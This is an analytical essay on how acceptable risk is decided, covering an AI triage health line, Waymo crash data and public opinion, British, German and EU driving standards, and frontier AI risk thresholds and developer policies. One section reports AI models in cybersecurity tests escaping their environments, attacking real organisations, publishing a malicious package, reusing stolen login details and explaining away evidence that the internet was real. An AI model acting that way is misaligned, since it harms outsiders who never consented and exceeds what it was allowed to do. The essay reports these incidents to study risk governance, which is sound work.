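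| Claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: the line misses fewer emergencies | An estimated 50 a year instead of 100 | The recorded callers were talking to a nurse, not a machine |
| Harm: the system misses fewer than 5% of native speakers' emergencies | 13 misses in 567, with a 95% range of 1.3% to 3.9% | Misses may come in clusters |
| Autonomy: callers know that a machine is answering and can switch to a nurse | Recorded trial calls and waiting times for a nurse | A frightened caller may not think of switching |
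| Fairness: no language group is worse off | Estimated misses for each group | Some calls will go to the wrong place, and only native speakers gain |
| Transparency: anyone can check these claims | Published results for each group, with a critic's comments | Few people will read them before they need to call |

The claim about harm is fairly strong. Even if clustering halved the information in the test, the upper end of the range would be about 4.8%, just inside the limit. The ALARP rule also requires the managers to look for further safeguards. Having a nurse listen again when the system's confidence is low would still cost much less than the harm it prevents. If this caught a third of the system's misses, as assumed earlier, the total would fall from 50 to about 37.

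Fairness is harder to establish. If a tenth of the emergencies from callers who aren't native speakers reach the AI system by mistake, it would miss 2 of those 20, and the nurses would miss 9 of the other 180. That makes 11, one more than now, so the claim would be false. Asking callers at the start, in several languages, whether they want a nurse would probably work better than guessing from their accents, but it won't catch everyone. To make up for the misrouted calls, the nurses would have to reduce their miss rate for this group from 5% to about 4.4%.

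These callers could also object that the line has become much safer for everyone else and no safer for them. Rejecting the plan for this reason is hard to justify, because 50 more emergencies would be missed among native speakers without preventing any among other callers. But asking for a share of the gain seems reasonable. If other callers make 20,000 of the 200,000 calls, the AI system takes over the other 180,000. A second nurse could then listen to each of the 20,000 using about a ninth of the time saved. This would also help with misdirected calls.

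The plan should also protect the nurses, who, like Dora, could end up with the hardest calls and the blame for the system's mistakes. It should name a manager who is accountable for those mistakes and give nurses enough time for each call.

On this evidence, the managers should deploy the system in stages for native speakers, with immediate access to a nurse, second checks on uncertain calls, and part of the saved time reserved for other callers. They should not use it for the other callers until a new version has passed a test that includes enough of their emergencies. If the managers can't fund the extra nursing time, the claim about fairness fails, and they should postpone the launch even though launching would reduce the total number of misses.

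### Objections to deciding by argument

One worry is that people write assurance cases to persuade. Somebody who has to show a system is acceptable will look for evidence that it is. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, a review described how a safety case can become a paper exercise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses a related criticism by Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

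Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, starting before anyone builds the system and continuing until its retirement. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not just because test planes don't crash. This is a good answer to concerns about safety cases written in the last week before a launch, but it is less convincing on bias, since someone can also spend years collecting favourable evidence.

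A more direct remedy is to have a critic write the opposing case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, because authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected them. But the original proposal was to replace safety cases with risk cases, so its rejection is little evidence against using a short opposing case as a check. For the health line, a patients' organisation could write two pages on why the plan should not go ahead, and the managers could publish them with their reply.

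Others object that many of the claims can't be measured. Porter and colleagues admit that they have no settled way to measure psychological harm or limits on autonomy, and Kaas and colleagues add that even good measures wouldn't put a patient's health and a clinician's skills on the same scale. This limitation is real, but it also applies to an average, because the weights contain the same judgements in a form that is harder to question. A written case can at least record what isn't known, and the managers can measure parts of a vague claim, such as how many callers who ask for a nurse reach one within a minute.

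There is also little hard evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible, not because studies had shown that they prevent accidents. This is a reason to keep fixed limits and independent tests alongside the argument, so that a dangerous system can't be approved on the basis of a badly reasoned case alone.

Finally, the author is often the developer. Three of the Dora study's six authors worked for the company that makes Dora, and had also helped write the study in which patients rated it highly. The paper still openly discusses risks to clinicians and to patients who don't speak English as a first language, and developers know things about their systems that outsiders don't. But readers can't count on such openness when a contract depends on the result. The health line's managers should use the supplier's evidence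 but write the case themselves. A reviewer whose job and budget don't depend on the launch should have the power to stop it.

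## When the safer system is not trusted: self-driving cars

The health line's managers could let callers who objected to the AI system keep their nurses, but pedestrians who dislike self-driving cars still have to cross the road in front of them. The fleet with the longest published record crashes far less often than human drivers. Yet most people in opinion polls don't want to ride in a self-driving car, and many don't want the cars on the road at all.

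### The safety record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes how many crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, and how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

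| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Luck can't explain the difference, even though three serious crashes is a small number. When a fleet has three, the 95% range for the expected number goes up to about nine, which is still 85% below 58.

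Crash rates for human drivers are harder to establish than Waymo's, since companies must report even minor crashes and ordinary drivers often don't. Waymo starts from police records and counts the vehicles in crashes, so a crash between two cars counts twice. It divides that count by the miles people drive in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then raises the injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes.

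The allowance for unreported crashes makes little difference to the conclusion. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made an independent comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (95% range 60% to 75%). The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, though Waymo's cars had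 driven very few miles there.

The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Unreported crashes explain part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice seems fairer, but the benchmark greatly affects the result. Waymo's current injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than its own benchmark, but would be only 47% lower than the IIHS figure.

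Empty cars also make the record look better, because fewer people can get hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's driverless cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined how often crashes caused an injury, for all companies that report to the American road safety regulator. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' more severe crashes and in 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that crashes in which an airbag opened, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, fell by a similar amount.

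Jang also found that in rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hits them, whereas the ratio for human drivers is one to one. Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's cars were 40% less likely per mile to be hit from behind. That estimate is uncertain, but it gives no sign that abrupt braking by the cars leads more people to run into them.

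Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo had none over the 50 million miles in that study, but an average human driver would also have had none about a third of the time. At the human rate, one would expect six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had been involved in only two, average human drivers would have two or fewer over that distance about 6% of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report deaths separately.

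The results also apply only to the conditions in which Waymo has driven. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo (2026) quotes, finds the consistency between cities reassuring. But other companies don't publish comparable mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey accepts that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but adds that the current data collection system couldn't keep track of a large expansion.

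### What people think of the cars

Public opinion of driverless cars in Los Angeles differs sharply from their safety record. Waymo's cars drove 67 million miles there without a serious-injury crash, while human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance. Yet only 9% of 1,280 county residents considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). The University of Southern California, which ran the survey, couldn't tell whether people distrusted the software or the human drivers around it. More women thought driverless cars were safe from harassment or crime (21%) than thought the same of rides with a driver (13%).

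Few people can judge self-driving cars from experience. About 7% of American adults had ridden in one by early 2026, although 81% knew that companies offered such rides, according to the TBD National Center, a transport research group. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 71% said they would be uncomfortable in a self-driving car.

The British are even more hostile. YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 adults in January whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on British roads, and 62% said no. In November, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of Britons were uneasy about them, which made Britain the most wary of the eight countries. Crash statistics may not reassure people much. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that people in Britain fear job losses most. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about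 self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable even though they tended to believe the cars would one day be as safe as human drivers.

People's approval of the cars is also separate from their willingness to use them. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while more of them were considering a ride. One possible reason is that the service reached more cities, so more people could use it and more had reason to complain.

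*Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 residents of the city, where Waymo began testing in October. Of those polled, 64% supported tests with a human driver on board, but only 36% supported paid rides without one, and 51% opposed them. If both rides cost $20, 71% would choose a car with a driver and 15% would choose Waymo. Waymo's share rose to 27% when its ride was $5 cheaper. About 45% expected driverless cars to make the streets more dangerous for people who walk or cycle, and 19% expected them to make the streets safer. Waymo's own data support those who expected safer streets, but those who expected more danger may have been thinking of a first winter in a city with snow, which neither Waymo's record nor its human benchmark covers to any extent.

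### Why people want more than parity

Even if everyone knew and believed the crash figures, many people would probably still refuse a car that was exactly as safe as a human driver. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) tested this with 499 people. Some judged whether they would accept given levels of traffic risk from self-driving cars, and others judged the same levels for human-driven cars. The paper compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group accepted, and estimated that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half the participants wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

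If one applies these factors to injuries, Waymo's 82% reduction makes its cars between five and six times as safe, which meets the first standard but falls far short of the second. The 68% reduction in the IIHS study makes them about three times as safe, which meets neither.

One explanation is that people compare the car with themselves. In 1981, the psychologist Ola Svenson found that 93% of a group of American students placed themselves in the more skilful half of drivers. *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) reports on a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 British drivers, 73% of whom would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) concludes from three studies with 4,566 participants that people's belief that they drive better than most, together with a general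 aversion to algorithms, leads them to demand extremely high levels of safety, and that it is hard to talk them out of it.

But the belief is sometimes correct. Suppose that a fifth of drivers cause 60% of crashes because they drink, speed or look at their phones. If everyone drives the same distance, the other four fifths have a crash rate of half the average (0.4 ÷ 0.8). For them, a self-driving car that is 30% safer than average would be 40% more dangerous than driving themselves (0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4), while one that is 68% safer than average would be about a third safer. So a sober, careful driver can reasonably reject the average driver as the safety standard, although far more people think they belong to this group than actually do. The argument also doesn't apply to pedestrians, who are exposed to drunk drivers however well they drive themselves.

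A second explanation is loss of control, which fits the older surveys of risk and the experiments with adjustable predictions. Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds* reports that 61% of more than 5,000 Europeans surveyed named loss of human control as a leading fear of AI. But taxi passengers don't control the car either, so their preference for a human driver must come partly from something else, perhaps the thought that the driver shares the danger.

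People may also mind new kinds of error more than familiar ones. In 2023 a driverless car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along the road after another vehicle had thrown the victim into its path. *Machines versus humans* (Liu, Du and Xu, 2019) reports five experiments in which 1,267 participants read about a crash involving either a self-driving car or a human driver. They tended to judge the same crash more severe when the car drove itself, even when somebody else had caused it. The paper attributes this to negative feelings that people already had about self-driving cars.

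Strange errors are a good reason for caution when a fleet is new, because nobody knows how common they are. They become a weaker reason as the fleet drives more miles, because the injury count includes any injuries they cause. They still justify some caution, because a record of separate crashes provides little evidence about the risk of a bad update to the whole fleet.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

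British law tries to address the objection about average drivers by comparing self-driving cars with better ones. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and making the roads safer with them than without them.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that ran from June to September, set out ten draft principles. Most describe how a good driver behaves. The car should follow the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and respond to the emergency services. It should take care around people such as cyclists and children, drive itself only within the limits of its design, and suit the country it operates in. The remaining principle is that it should improve road safety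 for all.

The department had issued a call for evidence in 2025. A companion document with the same title, *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises the 80 responses. They came mostly from organisations, including eleven road safety and road user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers, but no disability groups. The department also commissioned six workshops in three places, where members of the public learned about and discussed the "careful and competent" standard. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) reports on the workshops.

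| What some people asked for | What the draft does |
|---|---|
| A standard in terms of behaviour | Adopts it as the basis for the principles |
| Protection for every group of road users | Adopts it in a weaker form |
| A standard above "careful and competent" | Rejects it |
| A numerical target | Rejects it |
| Explanations of the car's decisions, and protection from hacking | Leaves them to other rules |

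Workshop participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more when they understood that it required better driving than the average driver's. They often found its wording ambiguous. One participant suggested using the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner.

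The hardest disagreement was about whether self-driving cars should have to be safer than a careful and competent human driver. Several respondents to the call for evidence argued that people expect far more of a self-driving car than of a human driver, as they do of trains and aircraft. The consultation cites a report by DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. The department replied that nobody had defined such a standard, and that requiring one would delay cars that might save lives. It would also depart from a United Nations regulation that uses nearly the same phrase as "careful and competent" and that, if adopted, should come into force in early 2027. These are fair points, but they are mainly reasons of convenience, and the department is accepting less public support in return for an earlier start.

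Its case against a numerical target before authorisation is stronger. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a new self-driving car has a lower rate, a developer would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash (3 ÷ 0.21). A pilot with 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need almost three years, and a single serious crash would lengthen the test considerably.

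Because the standard doesn't set a number, it depends on the department's assumption that if a car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That is plausible for people, because someone who drives well in a test can usually cope with a slightly different road. But software may handle a thousand ordinary junctions perfectly and then fail at one with an odd shadow across it, so an examiner who watches only behaviour may never see the rare failure that causes a death.

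Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers will become difficult again once the cars are on the road. The draft says that data on human drivers should represent sober, attentive and law-abiding people. But Waymo explains that nobody records how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. The government must still report each year on whether the fleet is as safe as these drivers. It will probably have to estimate their crash rate, and it would be better to publish the method before the first results come in.

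The draft principle also gives separate groups of road users weaker protection than the consultation describes. The consultation says that better overall safety shouldn't come at the expense of any group, but the principle says only that cars should avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group", which seems to permit a proportionate one. If deaths among car occupants fell by 100 and deaths among cyclists rose by two, a developer could argue that the increase was proportionate.

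For the health line, the British approach would compare the AI system with a rested nurse. Suppose nurses miss 4% of emergencies when rested and 8% at the end of a long shift, when a quarter of the emergencies come in. Their average is still 5% (0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 8%), but the limit would now be the rested nurse's 4%. The test gave a range of 1.3% to 3.9% for native speakers, so the system would only just pass, and it would fail if its misses came in clusters.

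YouGov found that 73% of Britons were uneasy two months after the consultation closed, so it can't have reassured many people so far. Few Britons are likely to have heard of the draft. A legal standard could still affect opinion later if the government can point to a car that it refused.

### Germany's balance of risks and the EU's number

Germany addressed this problem earlier. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry advised lawmakers that the state should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, which the commission called a "positive balance of risks". Read literally, this is a weaker requirement than the British standard, because a car slightly safer than the average driver would meet it, even with drunk drivers counted in the average. But the commission also put the protection of individuals above calculations of total benefit,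 so a reduction in total harm wouldn't automatically justify more deaths among cyclists.

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), based on accident data for existing road vehicles. At an average of 20 miles an hour in city traffic, that is one death per 200 million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in a fatal crash every 45 million miles, so the European limit is roughly four times stricter than the American average, though American roads are unusually dangerous.

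A developer cannot test a new car against such a limit by driving it, because 95% confidence would require 30 million hours without a death. That is 600 million miles, more than twice what Waymo has ever driven. The EU calls the limit indicative and lets manufacturers use another measure if they can show that the risk is reasonable compared with similar transport. In practice, manufacturers have to argue from simulations, track tests and the car's design. The limit still has some use, because the authority commits to it in advance and critics can check it later.

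### What waiting costs

Stricter standards take longer to meet, and people die on the roads in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared introducing self-driving cars once the cars were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In almost all the futures they modelled, introducing the cars earlier saved more lives, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. The cars would save some lives at once, and developers could use the experience to make the cars safer.

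Waymo cites the study when explaining why it doesn't wait for perfection. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an American road safety association complains that people have expected the cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

Waymo no longer faces the choice the study examines, because its cars are well past a 10% improvement. The argument still matters for a newcomer with a slightly better car and little experience.

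Its weak point is the assumption that the public will let the early cars continue. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, Cruise's and the one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, were enough to damage public confidence and end whole programmes. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and do a tenth of the driving would save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 over ten years. But a bad early crash might cause a backlash that delays much better cars by two years. If those cars would have been 75% safer and done half of the driving, the delay would lead to 15,000 more deaths a year, or 30,000 in all. The early start would then do more harm than good, on average, if the chance of such a backlash is above about 13% (4,000 ÷ 30,000).

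Nobody knows the real chance, and starting later wouldn't remove it, since even excellent cars will sometimes kill someone. But the calculation gives even developers who care only about the number of deaths a reason to hold back a car that is only marginally better. Based on their experiments, Liu, Du and Xu similarly warned that a lenient policy could lead to crashes that put people off the cars.

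Another reply is that the risk may fall on different people. The evidence so far is mostly favourable, because Waymo reports large reductions in risk for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The IIHS study is less clear about cyclists. Waymo's cars had three reportable crashes with them, which is a rate 19% higher than human drivers', but the uncertainty range runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's count of injured cyclists, 9 against an expected 65, is better evidence because it is larger. However, taxi drivers may lose their income whatever happens to the crash rate, and no safety standard compensates them.

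Some people object that those who share the road with self-driving cars never agreed to the experiment. After a Waymo car hit a dog in San Francisco, the city supervisor Jackie Fielder urged California to let residents vote on whether self-driving cars may operate in their communities, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. It's reasonable not to require every pedestrian to agree, because nobody consents to drunk drivers either, and a ban also imposes a risk on people who didn't choose it. But these reasons don't justify leaving residents out of the decision altogether, since they can vote for the politicians who set the rules for human drivers.

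Consulting residents delays the service, but a city can estimate how many crashes the delay would allow. Waymo's fleet now drives over 4 million miles a week and, on the company's figures, prevents about 46 serious crashes a year. For a service a tenth of that size, a year's delay would mean four or five additional serious crashes, assuming that average human drivers cover those miles in the meantime. Residents will disagree about whether a consultation justifies that many crashes, and the city should give them the estimate when it consults them.

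Residents may still say no to driverless cars. When the Toronto poll asked what should happen next, 11% wanted a permanent paid service, 30% wanted a trial of driverless rides in selected areas, 35% wanted to continue testing with a driver on board, and 18% wanted to end the tests. A limited trial without drivers would therefore go further than most residents wanted, even though more than half would accept some form of testing. A city in this position could keep a driver on board for a fixed period, publish the crash figures for its own streets, and then ask residents again.

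## When the risk falls on people who never chose it: the most capable AI models

The developer of a very capable general-purpose model has no specific group of people to ask whether they accept its risks, in the way that a city considering driverless taxis can ask the people who use its streets. These models write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and criminals can misuse the same abilities. If someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the harm falls on patients who may never have heard of the developer.

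Users' approval therefore can't settle whether to release such a model. Users judge how well it does what they ask, so a criminal may approve of it because it helped an attack succeed. An opt-out doesn't protect the people at risk either, because a hospital can't opt out of an attack the way a caller to the health line can ask for a nurse. If the health line's system ran on a general-purpose model, callers' acceptance of it for sorting calls wouldn't show whether the developer should have released the model to everyone else.

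### Tests that reached outsiders

In 2026, safety tests exposed several organisations to this kind of risk. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

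All four happened during exercises in which the model had to break into an imaginary company's network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they did. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the imaginary one and reached several hundred rows of its data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. The model used login details from one of those systems to enter a security firm's database.

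These organisations hadn't agreed to any of this, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Security testers normally get an organisation's permission before they attack its network. Approval from Claude's users couldn't have replaced that permission, and one of the models was an internal research model.

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up, because the models, in their written reasoning, mostly treated the real internet as a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun parts of the worst case with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models tended to explain away inconvenient evidence and to pursue a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed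 that the problem was this serious.

The models stuck to their exercises and did not hide what they did. Anthropic also found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that an ordinary user's chatbot will break into a company, but much better evidence that a developer can expose outsiders to risk before it has decided to release a model. Public bodies can also expose outsiders to risk. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests.

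### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

If outsiders can't accept or refuse a risk, somebody has to set a limit for them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be, while a capability threshold is a limit on what a model may be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. For example, the developer might need stronger safeguards once a model can give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

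Outsiders care about the risk itself, but nobody can estimate it reliably yet. Capabilities are easier to test but are only a rough guide to risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

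An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the risk threshold is that, in the year after its release, a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance that criminals cause $1 billion of damage in a single cyberattack. The developer estimates that 200 criminal groups would attempt such an attack and that 5% of them could get past the model's safeguards. The model would raise each of those groups' chances of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The added chance is then approximately

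200 × 0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.002

or 0.2 percentage points, which is twice the limit. The developer could meet the limit by improving the safeguards so that only 2.5% of groups get past them.

To show that the model meets the limit, the developer would need evidence for all three numbers:

- Police and intelligence agencies would have to estimate how many groups there are.
- Hired attackers could test the safeguards. About 120 independent attempts without a success would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% get through. But real criminals share their methods, so one successful trick could let in many groups at once.
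- Security specialists could attack practice networks with and without the model's help. No affordable trial can detect a change from 1 to 3 in 10,000, so experts would have to judge what success on a practice network means for a real attack.

If each of the three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27. The true figure could then be anywhere from 0.007 to 5.4 percentage points, so the calculation can't show whether the model meets the limit.

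The developer can still use it to choose a capability threshold. If ten groups get past the safeguards, the limit allows the model to add 1 in 10,000 to each group's chance of success, doubling that chance. The developer could ask experts what test result would suggest a doubling. The experts might choose the ability to take over a practice network of a certain size without human help. Any model that could do this would need stronger safeguards before release. Errors in the estimate carry over to the threshold, but testers can at least check whether a model has reached it.

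Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of the company's thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Capability thresholds also leave out part of the risk. In the test incidents, harm depended not only on the models' skill at breaking into systems but also on how they behaved and on a misconfigured network.

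### Why the estimates are so uncertain

There have been few large AI accidents from which to calculate a rate, and researchers don't understand well why the models fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues add that a company with a risk threshold to meet has a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest having separate assessors estimate each step towards a harm, so that no single person can easily skew the overall estimate.

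Whether a risk threshold covers each danger separately or all of them together can matter as much as the number. US rocket-launch regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the permitted total almost unchanged. An authority that set one limit for AI-assisted cyberattacks and then repeated it for nine other dangers would allow ten times as much total risk.

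Thresholds usually cover only the risk that a model adds, so they need a baseline. Suppose twelve developers each release one model a year that adds exactly 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Each release is within the limit, but together they add about 1.2 points. If each developer includes its competitors' models in the baseline, it can argue that its own model makes little difference because criminals could use another one. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

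### How other industries set the level

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, medicines and food. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide what level of risk is acceptable, weighing the technology's advantages against its dangers. Developers must then show that their product is safe enough, and government or independent inspectors check it at the start and again later. Özcan finds that AI companies mostly govern themselves and that government oversight rests largely on voluntary commitments. Newer laws have changed this somewhat, but companies still choose what level of risk is acceptable.

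Regulators can't simply copy an acceptable level of risk from another industry. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Maritime regulators instead used airlines' revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries. Using revenue would also mean treating customers' payments as a reason to impose risk on people who aren't customers.

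Aviation and nuclear regulators have had decades to collect data, and the products they regulate have narrower purposes than a general-purpose model. These are good reasons to expect less precise limits for AI, but they don't explain why the company that wants to release a model should set those limits. A risk threshold can also be useful without deciding each case by itself. American nuclear regulators use thresholds mainly to decide which safety measures to require, much as Koessler and colleagues propose for AI.

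### Who decides now

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* twelve AI developers that have published policies for severe risks. The policies of three leading companies are vague about acceptable risk: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and its successor, *Version 3.4* (2026); OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*; and the safety process described by Google DeepMind (2025). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also covers decisions about acceptable risk.

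| Document | Wording on acceptable risk | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Keep risks "below acceptable levels" | The company |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Explain whether risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | The chief executive and a designated safety officer |
| OpenAI | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risks of severe harm | The company |
| Google DeepMind | Severe risks "minimised to an acceptable level" | A governance body within the company |
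| European Commission | Proceed only if risks "are determined to be acceptable" | The developer, which reports its reasons to the EU's AI Office |

None of these passages gives a probability. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's safeguards, and one could say the same of the others. Google DeepMind (2025) later promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which at least commits it to recording a decision.

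GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it reworded its policy to separate what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Its board and a separate trust must now approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. That argument is plausible, but every developer can make it, and outsiders are no safer when several companies impose the risk instead of one.

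Under the EU code, developers must give more detail. For each major risk, a developer must normally define measurable levels based on capabilities, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must explain why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or users get around the safeguards. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. But the developer can express the risk in a word such as "moderate", so it can follow the code without estimating a probability.

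The code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are mandatory. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including by recalling models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A public authority can therefore challenge a company's judgment, but the company still writes the first version of the standard.

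California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, according to CIO Dive. Enterprise DNA (2026), a business site, reports that developers must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This is only half of a risk threshold because it sets the amount of harm but not how likely that harm is allowed to be, whereas HSE's limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people sets both.

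OpenAI responded to both sets of rules with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary for the EU code. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The laws have made the companies explain their own limits but haven't replaced those limits with publicly set ones.

### What happened when developers asked the public

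The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports an early attempt to involve outsiders. In June 2023, the project asked 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population, what they wanted to make sure of in making AI safe. Participants chose between pairs of statements and could add their own. They wrote 44 of the 136 statements on the final list, including the five most popular.

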